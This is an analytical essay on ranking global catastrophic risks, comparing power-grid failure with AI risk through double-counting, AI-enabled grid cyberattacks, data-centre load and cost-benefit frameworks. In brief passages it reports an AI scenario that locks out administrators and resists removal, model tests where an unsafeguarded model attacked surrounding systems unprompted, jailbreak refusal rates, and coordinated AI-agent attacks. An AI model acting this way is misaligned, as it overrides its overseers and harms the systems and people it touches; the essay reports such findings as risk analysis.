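If a hostile AI blacked out a continent, the result would be both a grid failure and an AI catastrophe. Most risks on most lists are linked in this way. Nuclear war can cause famine, and climate change can help to cause a war. One objection to ranking grid failure and AI together is that a ranking should compare separate things, but that would rule out ranking most other risks too.

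The overlap between risks is a counting problem that statisticians have long faced in death records. If someone has a stroke, spends weeks in bed and dies of pneumonia, statisticians count one death, usually under the stroke because it started the sequence. Grid failure and AI can appear on the same list if whoever ranks them also counts each catastrophe once and states the rule for deciding which risk it is counted under.

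Events that fit two risk categories are easy to find. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a scenario, originally by Kalra and Boudreaux, in which an AI that protects computer systems becomes so strict that it locks out the administrators and then resists removal. The damage estimate is based on what would have happened if Hurricanes Sandy and Maria had each hit the whole United States. AI is the cause, but the harm resembles that of a storm that wrecks ports, hospitals and power lines.

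### Counting each catastrophe once

Suppose that over the next century there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe, a 3% chance of a nuclear war and a 2% chance of a months-long blackout across a continent. Nuclear war causes half of the blackout risk, or 1 percentage point, while AI and solar storms cause 0.5 points each. All these numbers are invented. Adding the headline figures gives:

5% + 3% + 2% = 10%

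This counts the blackouts from nuclear war and AI twice, once under their cause and again under the grid. Only the solar blackouts are new, so the correct total is:

5% + 3% + 0.5% = 8.5%

Even 8.5% is too high if the risks overlap in other ways. For example, if false warnings from AI systems started the nuclear wars that account for 0.5 percentage points of the risk, the total would fall to 8%.

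Each headline figure is still right on its own, but adding them would count the overlapping risk twice. Preventing every nuclear war would remove 3 points of risk. Preventing every long blackout would remove up to 2, and possibly less, because a nuclear war could be a catastrophe even if the power stayed on.

The order of the list depends on whether it ranks triggers or the systems that fail. To rank systems, we also have to say what fails in the catastrophes that don't involve a long blackout. The next table divides those catastrophes by the first critical system to fail, again using invented numbers.

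| Trigger | Government | Electricity | Food | Public health | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.5% | 0 | 1.5% | 5% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0 | 3% |
| Solar storm | 0 | 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Total | 3.5% | 2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 8.5% |

The right-hand column ranks the triggers. AI comes first, followed by nuclear war and solar storms, and electricity is not on the list. In the bottom row, which ranks the failing systems, electricity comes second and AI does not appear. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table even if one calls grid failure a leading risk and the other leaves it out.

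A nuclear war that also destroyed the grid would probably kill more people than the same war with the grid intact. A ranking should count the war once and include those extra deaths in its entry. One catastrophe can also make another less likely. A long loss of industry, for example, would delay AGI.

### How big an AI-enabled attack would have to be

Matthew van der Merwe examines one of these overlaps in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He estimates that an AI-enabled cyberattack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to do $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

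A real attack gives some idea of the gap. In 2015 a Russian military unit cut off more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours, according to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). If "several" means six, then:

Ukraine: 200,000 people × 6 hours = 1.2 million person-hours

$100 billion scenario: 100 million people × 168 hours = 16.8 billion person-hours

The second figure is 14,000 times the first. Recent attacks have not come much closer. In July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers shut down a British power plant for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). Millares (2026) reports in *UK Power Plant Outage Puts Cyber Governance in Focus* that the government confirmed an incident but said it involved a small generator and posed no wider risk.

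Van der Merwe found no single technical obstacle that stops attackers from causing the $100 billion blackout. The main obstacle seems to be organisation, because attackers would have to coordinate many different abilities against dozens to hundreds of targets. The most capable states may already be able to do this. Outside a war, though, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them, so it is unclear whether better AI would much change the risk they pose.

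AI could matter more by giving a much less skilled group the abilities of a state. But van der Merwe thinks an AI that could do that would probably pose more serious risks in other domains. He concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor trigger for expensive safeguards designed to prevent it. He suggests that attacks that do $10 billion of damage, which look qualitatively easier, may be more useful to watch for. This makes sense, since a company that waited until its model could enable the larger attack might already have missed several other dangers.

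Van der Merwe thinks grid attackers lack coordination, but this organisational limit may not last. About 700 AI agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face. However, attacking one company is much easier than attacking hundreds of targets and keeping the power off for a week.

Fear of retaliation also deters only deliberate attacks. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raises the possibility in Axios' *The Big One* that a state already inside a critical system could accidentally cause an outage if it lost control of an AI agent. The former officials and security experts Axios interviewed tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack. A state might also choose an attack small enough to avoid a clear response. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models one that cuts power to about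 a million customers and costs billions of dollars. Both possibilities give further reason to watch for attacks costing well under $100 billion.

### Comparing the Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout*, published by Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge in 2015, describes a scenario of almost the same size. A cyberattack cuts power to 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC. According to Insurance Journal, the American economy loses $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion, and more people die as health and safety systems fail.

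The lower Lloyd's figure is about $2,600 for each person who loses power, compared with $1,000 in van der Merwe's scenario. The difference could come from how long the power stays off or from which losses each estimate includes. The number of people affected doesn't determine the cost on its own, and $100 billion is not a natural boundary between a bad blackout and a catastrophe.

Both scenarios would be national disasters, but $100 billion is only 1% of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic used as a threshold for a global catastrophe. The most extreme Lloyd's scenario reaches roughly a tenth of that threshold. Bostrom and Cirkovic's alternative threshold is 10 million deaths. If a week-long blackout killed 10,000 people, a figure chosen only for illustration, the toll would be a thousandth of that.

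Ordinary cybercrime could do as much economic damage without causing a blackout. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If the central estimate is right, a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year.

A cyberattack would become a global catastrophe only if the blackout lasted much longer or spread much further. Johansmeyer (2025) compared past blackouts and found no significant civil unrest after them. He also notes that the damage from cyberattacks is often reversible. These findings are somewhat reassuring about an attack that operators can undo, but much less so about one that destroys equipment that takes years to replace.

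When a state uses AI tools to attack a grid, it is unclear how much of the risk to count under AI. Suppose the chance of a major grid attack is 1% a decade without AI and 3% with it (both figures are invented). Counting the full 3% as AI risk would include attacks that would have happened without AI. A fairer division counts the extra 2 percentage points under AI and the remaining 1 under hostile states, which reduces AI's share by a third and leaves the total unchanged.

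### What OpenAI's Critical rating means for grids

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to be rated above High.

A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI describes no test on a power grid or the equipment that runs one.

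The rating is therefore good evidence that Astra could help a capable attacker, but it doesn't show that Astra could cause a long blackout. OpenAI explains the decision mostly in terms of the first condition, and van der Merwe doesn't think technical skill is what large-scale attackers mainly lack. Clear evidence that Astra meets the second condition would be more worrying for grids, because running a whole operation from a general goal is closer to the coordination these attackers would need.

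The security company Irregular also reached a more cautious conclusion in an outside test. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may not contradict OpenAI, since the tests differed and "hardened" covers a wide range of protection.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other safeguards for the requests it doesn't refuse. Utilities can use the same abilities to find flaws in their own systems before an attacker does, but fixing those flaws can be slow when the equipment has to keep running.

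OpenAI also set traps to see whether models would attack surrounding computer systems without a user asking them to, instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but these tests only show how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of.

### Data centres and the strain on supply

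AI can weaken a grid without anyone attacking it. Data centres use a lot of electricity, and their demand can change within seconds. On 4 May 2026, NERC sent grid companies an alert about data centres, titled *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), it was a Level 3 alert, the most serious kind, and only the third in NERC's history.

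When grid voltage dips, a data centre may switch to its own backup supply to protect its computers. If many do this at once, the grid suddenly loses a large amount of demand. Generators are then producing more power than customers are using, so the frequency rises, and the voltage can rise too. Losing demand can therefore endanger the grid. The Iberian blackout involved a rapid rise in voltage, though that rise had other causes.

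Climate Solutions Law reports that large computing loads had already disconnected unexpectedly from both the Texas grid and the one that covers most of eastern North America before the alert. NERC (2026) acknowledges that planning studies had not predicted the losses that led to the alert. NERC says in its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) that the changes leave operators little or no time to respond.

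NERC asked for seven actions, including better computer models of data centres, tests before they connect, and direct communication between their owners and grid operators. Companies had to reply by 3 August but face no penalty for ignoring the advice. Binding standards could follow in 2027 if federal regulators approve them, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* (2026).

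NERC's 2026 reliability report is less alarming about the grid as a whole. It found that the North American system remained reliable in 2025, although new risks were reducing the margin for error (American Public Power Association, 2026). Part of the problem has little to do with AI. Unplanned outages took 9.2% of conventional generation out of service, a rate that rarely exceeds 8%, and most large coal units are over 40 years old (Utility Dive, 2026).

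The longer forecasts depend much more on AI. NERC expects summer peak demand to rise by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of data centres, according to Power Magazine. That is 69% more than the increase it forecast a year earlier. NERC's chief executive, Robb (2026), told Congress that 13 of its 23 assessment areas face problems securing enough supply over the next decade. But companies may never build some of the data centres in these forecasts. Marshall (2026) reports in *Data center slowdown eases risks to summer grid* that lower-than-expected demand from data centres had already reduced the risk of outages for the summer of 2026.

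Energy Connects' *Half of Americans at High Risk of Power Shortfalls Amid AI Boom* reports that NERC rates the risk of blackouts as elevated or worse in areas where over 200 million people live. That is twice the 100 million in van der Merwe's scenario, but the threat is far milder. The figure counts everyone who lives where demand might exceed supply at some point. If that happened, operators would usually cut off some customers for a few hours and reconnect them when demand fell, without having to replace any large transformers.

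Shortages like these, and the four-day loss of a small British generator, matter to a list of global catastrophes only if they make a long blackout more likely. Texas came within minutes of a much longer blackout in 2021, so this could happen. A grid with few reserves is also more vulnerable to a solar storm. Data centres need large transformers too, so their builders compete with utilities for supply from the same factories.

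Expanding the grid can also give attackers more targets. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, said that expansion for AI was enlarging the "surface of attack" (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*). As of March 2026, the US had avoided a large-scale breach.

The effect of AI's electricity demand on catastrophic risk may still be small. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a Carrington-like storm in a decade, and heavier demand raises the chance that such a storm causes a months-long blackout from 10% to 12% (the 10% and 12% are invented). The risk of that blackout would rise from 0.4% to 0.48% a decade. A ranking by trigger would list the full 0.48% under solar storms, so AI's contribution would not appear.

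### Studying connections instead of hazards

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to pay more attention to this kind of connection. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) see that criticism as part of a wider move from single, dramatic hazards to what they call complex risk assessment. They say people often ask researchers what to worry about most, and they compare this question to the story of Noah, who survived because he knew which disaster was coming. They prefer to explore many possible disasters and make humanity better able to cope with all of them.

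The history of existential risk research helps explain why so many lists of global catastrophic risks include AI but not grid failure. Beard and Hobson trace much of the field's early growth to transhumanists, who hoped technology would transform humanity and feared that uncontrolled AI would prevent this. They think the field's focus on AI and biotechnology is still arguably disproportionate. That is a good reason to check what the lists leave out, but it doesn't show that the transhumanists were wrong about AI.

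Looking at connections can also reveal dangers that a ranking by hazard size would miss. One chapter in the anthology compares the locations of active volcanoes with those of important factories and shipping routes, and argues that a fairly small eruption in the wrong place could do global harm. The same could be true of a moderate solar storm that hit a grid with few spare transformers or arrived during a war.

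Cremer and Kemp also call the older approach elitist and want more people to take part. Wider participation could help decide what counts as a catastrophe, which is partly a question of values. It could also bring in people who know how a hospital or power station works in practice. It would not by itself improve estimates of how many transformers a storm would destroy.

The main drawback of the systemic view is that it is less precise. With five risks there are 20 possible links from one risk to another, and with ten there are 90. Most of these links have no good estimate, and these counts exclude catastrophes that need three or more things to go wrong together. A diagram can show that failed harvests contribute to war and that war damages grids. Unless someone estimates the strength of each link, the diagram can't show which danger is larger, and almost any problem can look like a cause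 of collapse.

Researchers can improve a ranking without estimating every link. In the invented example, nuclear war causes half of the long blackouts, so it would be worth finding out how much of the grid would survive such a war. The link from data centres to solar blackouts adds only 0.08 percentage points a decade, so even a large error in that estimate would hardly change the ranking.

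## From the size of a risk to its priority

Expected loss, or probability times harm, makes very different catastrophes comparable. But it ranks problems, and anyone with money to spend has to choose between actions. Suppose a nuclear war has a 10% chance of killing 100 million people this century and a pandemic has a 1% chance of killing the same number. The expected losses are 10 million and 1 million lives. If $1 billion would cut the chance of war from 10% to 9.99%, or the chance of the pandemic from 1% to 0.9%, it would save 10,000 lives in expectation if spent on war and 100,000 if spent on the pandemic. (All these figures are invented.)

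Baum and Barrett compare actions using:

cost-effectiveness = (probability without the action − probability with it) ÷ cost

This leaves out severity, because they treat all global catastrophes as equally bad. That assumption simplifies the comparison when nobody knows how bad each catastrophe would be, but it is a poor one for grid failure and AI. Human extinction would be worse than a blackout that kills 30 million people, so the change in probability still has to be multiplied by the harm.

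### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often have to choose a problem before they know which projects they could support. Many of them, particularly in the effective altruism movement, judge problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. These are three ratios that multiply to give the good done by an extra dollar:

| Factor | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Importance | good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved |
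| Tractability | percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in money |
| Neglectedness | percentage increase in money ÷ extra dollar |
| Product | good done ÷ extra dollar |

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in money each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. Neglectedness depends only on how much money a problem already gets. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase for a problem that gets $10 million a year but a 0.01% increase for one that gets $10 billion.

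The product is true by definition. It becomes a useful shortcut if tractability stays roughly constant as a field grows, which means that returns are logarithmic:

good done = k × ln(money spent) + a constant

good done by the next dollar = k ÷ money spent

Here k combines importance and tractability. Each doubling of funding then does the same amount of good, so if two problems have the same k, raising funding for one from $10 million to $20 million achieves as much as raising funding for the other from $10 billion to $20 billion.

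Suppose risk A is 50 times larger than risk B but gets 1,000 times as much money. If they are equally tractable, the next dollar does 1,000 ÷ 50 = 20 times as much good when spent on B. If B is 40 times harder to reduce, the ratio becomes 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5, and the next dollar does twice as much good when spent on A.

Even in the first case, A should still get more money in total than B. With logarithmic returns, the best split of a fixed budget is in proportion to k. If A and B are equally tractable, that split is 50 to 1, so B should get about 2% of the money instead of 0.1%. If B is 40 times harder to reduce, the best split is 2,000 to 1, and B already gets twice its share. The EIS Council's complaint that people ignore electromagnetic pulses is therefore only part of an argument for spending more on them.

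Deciding which spending to count can also be hard. Utilities spend heavily on reliability for ordinary commercial reasons, and some of that spending, such as on spare transformers, would help in a long blackout. For AI, Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* cites an estimate that less than $100 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risk in 2020. Spending has probably grown a lot since then. If it is now ten times higher, the next dollar would be worth a tenth as much, assuming logarithmic returns.

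Returns may not be logarithmic. A few spare transformers might be almost useless until there are enough to restart a whole region, so early spending could do less good than later spending. Returns can also fall much faster than the logarithm suggests. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and monitoring wastewater would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 more.

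If ten measures of equal cost each halved the remaining risk, the tenth would remove 1/512 as much risk as the first. If returns were logarithmic instead, spending ten times as much would reduce the value of the next dollar only to a tenth.

### How much future people count

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed. Baum and Barrett note that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, so there could be a great many such lives.

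Not everyone shares Parfit's view. Shulman and Thornley describe a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

The weight given to future people can reverse the ranking of grid failure and AI. In this invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is very low, as a sceptic might estimate, and a trillion people will live in the future if humanity's prospects are not destroyed.

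| | Long blackout | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | 5% | 0.01% |
| Deaths if it happens | 30 million | 8 billion |
| Expected deaths among people alive at the time | 1.5 million | 0.8 million |
| Chance that it ends humanity's future, if it happens | 1 in 1,000 | Certain |
| Expected loss of future lives | 50 million | 100 million |

The blackout is the larger risk to people alive at the time, but AI is the larger risk if future people count equally. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1%, AI would be the larger risk by either measure.

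Baum and Barrett object that Parfit's argument assumes the surviving 1% would soon recover. If they never did, the loss could be comparable to extinction. On the table's figures, the two risks would be about equal if 1 in 500 long blackouts ended humanity's future. For someone who cares mostly about future people, grid failure's priority therefore depends much more on whether survivors would rebuild than on how many people die in the first year.

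Governments usually use a discount rate to give future benefits less weight. At 3% a year, a death in 100 years counts about a nineteenth as much as a death today, and at 7% it counts less than an eight-hundredth. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), a study from National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, argues that such rates suit projects lasting a few decades but not the survival of the species. Its main calculation uses no discounting.

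### The case from people alive today

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes even if future generations don't matter at all. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. It would include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms-control work and AI safety research. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and calculate the benefit as follows:

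1. The programme cuts the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by at least 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
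5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces it to $646 billion.

They calculate that about 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, which is still more than the programme costs.

The weakest step is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They estimate, mostly from Ord's figures, that the total risk is about 1.85% a decade, so the programme would have to remove about a twentieth of it. Someone who thinks the risk is ten times lower would have to believe that the programme could remove more than half. But a cut of about 0.06 points would be enough to break even, and Shulman and Thornley's best guess is 0.5 points.

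The pandemic part of the argument is better supported because the frequency of pandemics can be estimated from past events. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If such pandemics happen about once a century, reducing the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, regardless of how likely a much worse pandemic is.

They don't consider the grid, but the same method works for it. If a months-long blackout would kill 30 million Americans, avoiding those deaths would be worth about $107 trillion, at $7 million a life and with the same discounting. Kappenman's $1 billion scheme to protect the American grid against solar storms would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of the blackout over the decade by 0.001 percentage points, which is about 3% of the low estimate of 0.03%.

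This result depends heavily on the death toll. If the blackout killed 300,000 people, the scheme would have to remove 0.09 percentage points of risk to pay for itself in lives saved, which is three times the whole risk under the low estimate. Under the high estimate of 2% a decade, it would need to remove only about a twentieth of the risk. Better estimates of how many people would die would therefore help this decision about as much as better estimates of how often storms occur.

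Both grid protection and AI safety can pass this kind of test, but giving more weight to future people would change how much money each should get. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that nuclear war causes an existential catastrophe at only 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect that a government that cared mainly about the distant future would move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. Grid failure is similar to nuclear war here, because a long blackout is much more likely than a permanent collapse.

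Such a government would also build refuges where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild. The refuges would save few people alive today, so they would do badly in an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley suggest funding them as far as citizens are willing to pay for future generations. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually.

### When high risk makes safety less valuable

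David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that making the world safer can be less valuable when the world is more dangerous, although the reverse seems natural. His simplest model, which comes from Ord, gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and everything after it is v ÷ r.

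With a risk of 20% a century, survival is worth five centuries. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10% × 5, or half a century. With a risk of 2%, halving it adds only 1 point to the chance of survival, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again half a century. If f is the fraction of this century's risk that people remove:

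gain = f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The risk cancels out. The same cut in percentage points is worth less in a more dangerous world. Removing one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2%, but a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people might live in them or people's lives might be better. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries as valuable as this one. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is worth 10 times as much as this one, and if it grows quadratically, 100 times as much.

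| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |

Growth makes safety more valuable, but by much less when the risk is high. Without growth, even cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century would be worth only five-ninths as much as one century.

People who think existential risk is both high and overwhelmingly important therefore usually need what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. It holds that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 more centuries on average, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is poor.

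Advanced AI is one possible reason to expect risk to fall in the future. Baum and Barrett suggest that a superintelligence with safe goals might help prevent other catastrophes. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason to put AI safety first, since success might protect all later generations. But if controlling AI remains dangerous for thousands of years, surviving this century achieves much less.

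Likewise, preventing a permanent grid collapse preserves only as much of the future as the other risks would leave. If AI carries a 20% risk of extinction every century, preventing the collapse saves about five centuries of expected value. Pessimism about AI therefore weakens the long-term case for protecting the grid, but it barely affects Shulman and Thornley's argument, because most of the benefits they count go to people alive today.

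A reply to Thorstad, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that the yearly risk might be much lower than 0.1%. It also quotes Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. This uncertainty greatly affects the estimated value of survival. If the long-run risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% a century, survival is worth about 500 centuries on average, with nearly all of that value coming from the 0.1% case. Using the average risk of 10% would suggest only 10 centuries.

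Thorstad's argument is therefore a good objection to anyone confident that risk will stay high, but it is weaker against someone who gives long-term safety even a modest chance. In a later paper, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), he argues that correcting three common mistakes puts the value of reducing existential risk well below the leading estimates.

### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

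Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that it can be a mistake for a government to prevent every catastrophe for which the benefits exceed the costs when those costs are large compared with the economy.

In one of their examples, two catastrophes will certainly happen in the future unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption, meaning the goods and services that people use. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Losses hurt more when people are poorer, so they measure welfare as:

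welfare = −(1 ÷ consumption now) − (1 ÷ consumption later)

Consumption starts at 1, and a welfare figure closer to zero is better.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of consumption to prevent either catastrophe, so each is worth preventing on its own at a cost of 35%. But preventing both is worse than preventing only one. Someone who had already agreed to give up 40% to prevent one would give up at most a third of what was left to prevent the other, which is less than the 35% cost.

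It can also be wrong to start with the best project and work down the list. In another example, preventing catastrophe A costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it, while preventing B or C costs a fifth and is worth three-eighths. Martin and Pindyck convert these figures into welfare terms and choose the combination with the highest score:

score = (1 + sum of the benefits) ÷ product of (1 + each cost)

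They summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply".

| Catastrophes prevented | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1 + 1) ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| A, B and C | (1 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ (1.5 × 1.25 × 1.25) | 1.37 |
| B and C | (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) ÷ (1.25 × 1.25) | 1.41 |

A is the best choice if society can prevent only one, but the best plan of all leaves it out.

Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to rough estimates for seven catastrophes: a very severe virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. If people are moderately averse to risk, society should prevent all of them except climate change and earthquakes. If people are much more averse to risk, it should prevent climate change too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. The estimates are speculative, and the list includes neither AI nor grid failure, but the example shows that a ranking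 can depend on attitudes to risk even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

The usual test works reasonably well for a few cheap projects. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost about $40 billion a year, less than 0.2% of the American economy. Even so, if society were already preventing the catastrophes that Martin and Pindyck's rule selects, a small extra project would need benefits of about 1.5 times its cost under moderate risk aversion, and 4.8 times under strong risk aversion. The most cautious version of Shulman and Thornley's case has a benefit-cost ratio of 1.6, so it would pass only under moderate risk aversion. Their best guess is a ratio above 5, which would pass under both.

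A $1 billion scheme to protect grid transformers costs too little to affect other projects much. Halting AI development for decades might affect them a lot, because it could mean giving up a large share of future income. Whether a halt was worthwhile could depend on what else society was paying to prevent.

### Very small probabilities and deep uncertainty

Baum and Barrett describe a choice between saving one life for certain and having a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing human extinction. Counting only people alive today, the gamble saves about 0.8 lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the certain option. If a trillion future people count too, it saves about 100. Even then, they don't think the gamble is obviously better, partly because saving one person could also have lasting effects.

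Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 10 billion from a chance of 1 in 10 trillion, but in this example the difference decides which option is better. The problem gets worse if the future could have infinite value. Any action that slightly reduced the risk of extinction would then have infinite expected value, and the calculation could no longer rank such actions. Philosophers use the word "fanaticism" for giving too much weight to tiny chances of enormous gains.

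The main arguments about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities, since even the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. The case for protecting the grid doesn't either, if it is based on deaths during the blackout. But on the figures used earlier, the chance that a blackout causes a permanent collapse could be as low as 1 in 330,000 per century. An argument for grid protection based mainly on future generations may therefore have a fanaticism problem.

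People often can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the possible outcomes. Economists call this deep uncertainty. One way to deal with it is to work out how likely a catastrophe would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, as with the $1 billion grid scheme. If the measure is worthwhile at every plausible probability, people can support it without agreeing on the risk. If it is worthwhile only at some of them, research that narrows the range, such as tests on transformers, may be more valuable than starting immediately.

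*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* instead repeats its calculation with different levels of risk, discount rates and growth rates. It finds large benefits from halving all human-caused catastrophic risk over the next 100 years across a considerable range of plausible risk levels. But the study assumes this reduction without describing a programme that would achieve it, so it is better evidence that safety is valuable than that any particular project is worth its cost. It also holds natural risks constant, which would leave out any benefit from protecting grids against solar storms.

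The same paper reviews other recent work, most of which considers one risk at a time. Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that the world should invest a significant part of its income in preventing extinction from AI. A 2016 review by Mechler found that measures against ordinary disasters typically return about four times their cost. That is somewhat encouraging for grid protection, which uses similar engineering, but it is weak evidence about AI safety, where researchers don't yet know which measures would work on much more capable systems.

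### Spreading the money

A donor who wants to save as many lives as possible on average should choose the option with the highest expected benefit, even if it is very uncertain. Such a donor therefore shouldn't spread money just to reduce the chance of a large loss, as investors do. Diminishing returns are a better reason to spread it. A donor with $1 million will hardly change the value of the next dollar in a large field and can reasonably give it all to one project, but a government with $10 billion could use up the best opportunities in a small field and should then move on to others.

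Baum and Barrett compare the problem to packing a knapsack, where one large item may leave no room for several smaller ones that are worth more together. With a budget of $10 billion, one project might use all the money and reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, while three others might each cost $3 billion and reduce it by 0.2 points. Together the three would reduce the risk by 0.6 points and leave $1 billion unspent. They would achieve less if they undermined one another, as the two measures against engineered pathogens do, so a funder has to assess the whole combination.

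There is also a case for concentrating on a single risk. The Taiwanese study points out that one risk may be far larger than all the rest, and AI might be such a risk. If the largest risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000 a year and the next is 1 in 10 billion, cutting the largest by a tenth does more for human survival than halving all the others. But a tenth of the largest risk could be much harder to remove than half of a smaller one, and the comparison doesn't count disasters that kill millions without causing extinction.

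Some measures help against several catastrophes, which makes them easier to justify when nobody agrees on the probabilities. Hardened grid equipment protects against solar storms and nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but Baum and Barrett note that it doesn't help with other global catastrophes. Spare capacity in supply chains and local food production would help after a pandemic, a nuclear war or a long blackout. General resilience would do little against a superintelligence determined to kill everyone, so AI safety would still need its own funding.

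## A model that sets preparation for grid loss against AI safety

In 2021, Denkenberger and colleagues published a model that compares preparing for a loss of industry with research on AGI safety, based on how much each does for humanity's long-term future per dollar. They chose AGI because they consider it the greatest existential risk, and because donors who worry about such risks spend more on it than on any other. A cause that compares well with AGI safety would have a strong claim on some of that money.

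Denkenberger and colleagues write, in a version of the paper they posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that AGI safety is more important overall than preparing for grid loss and should get more money in total. They argue for preparation because hardly anyone has paid for it yet, not because grid loss is the bigger danger.

### What the money would buy

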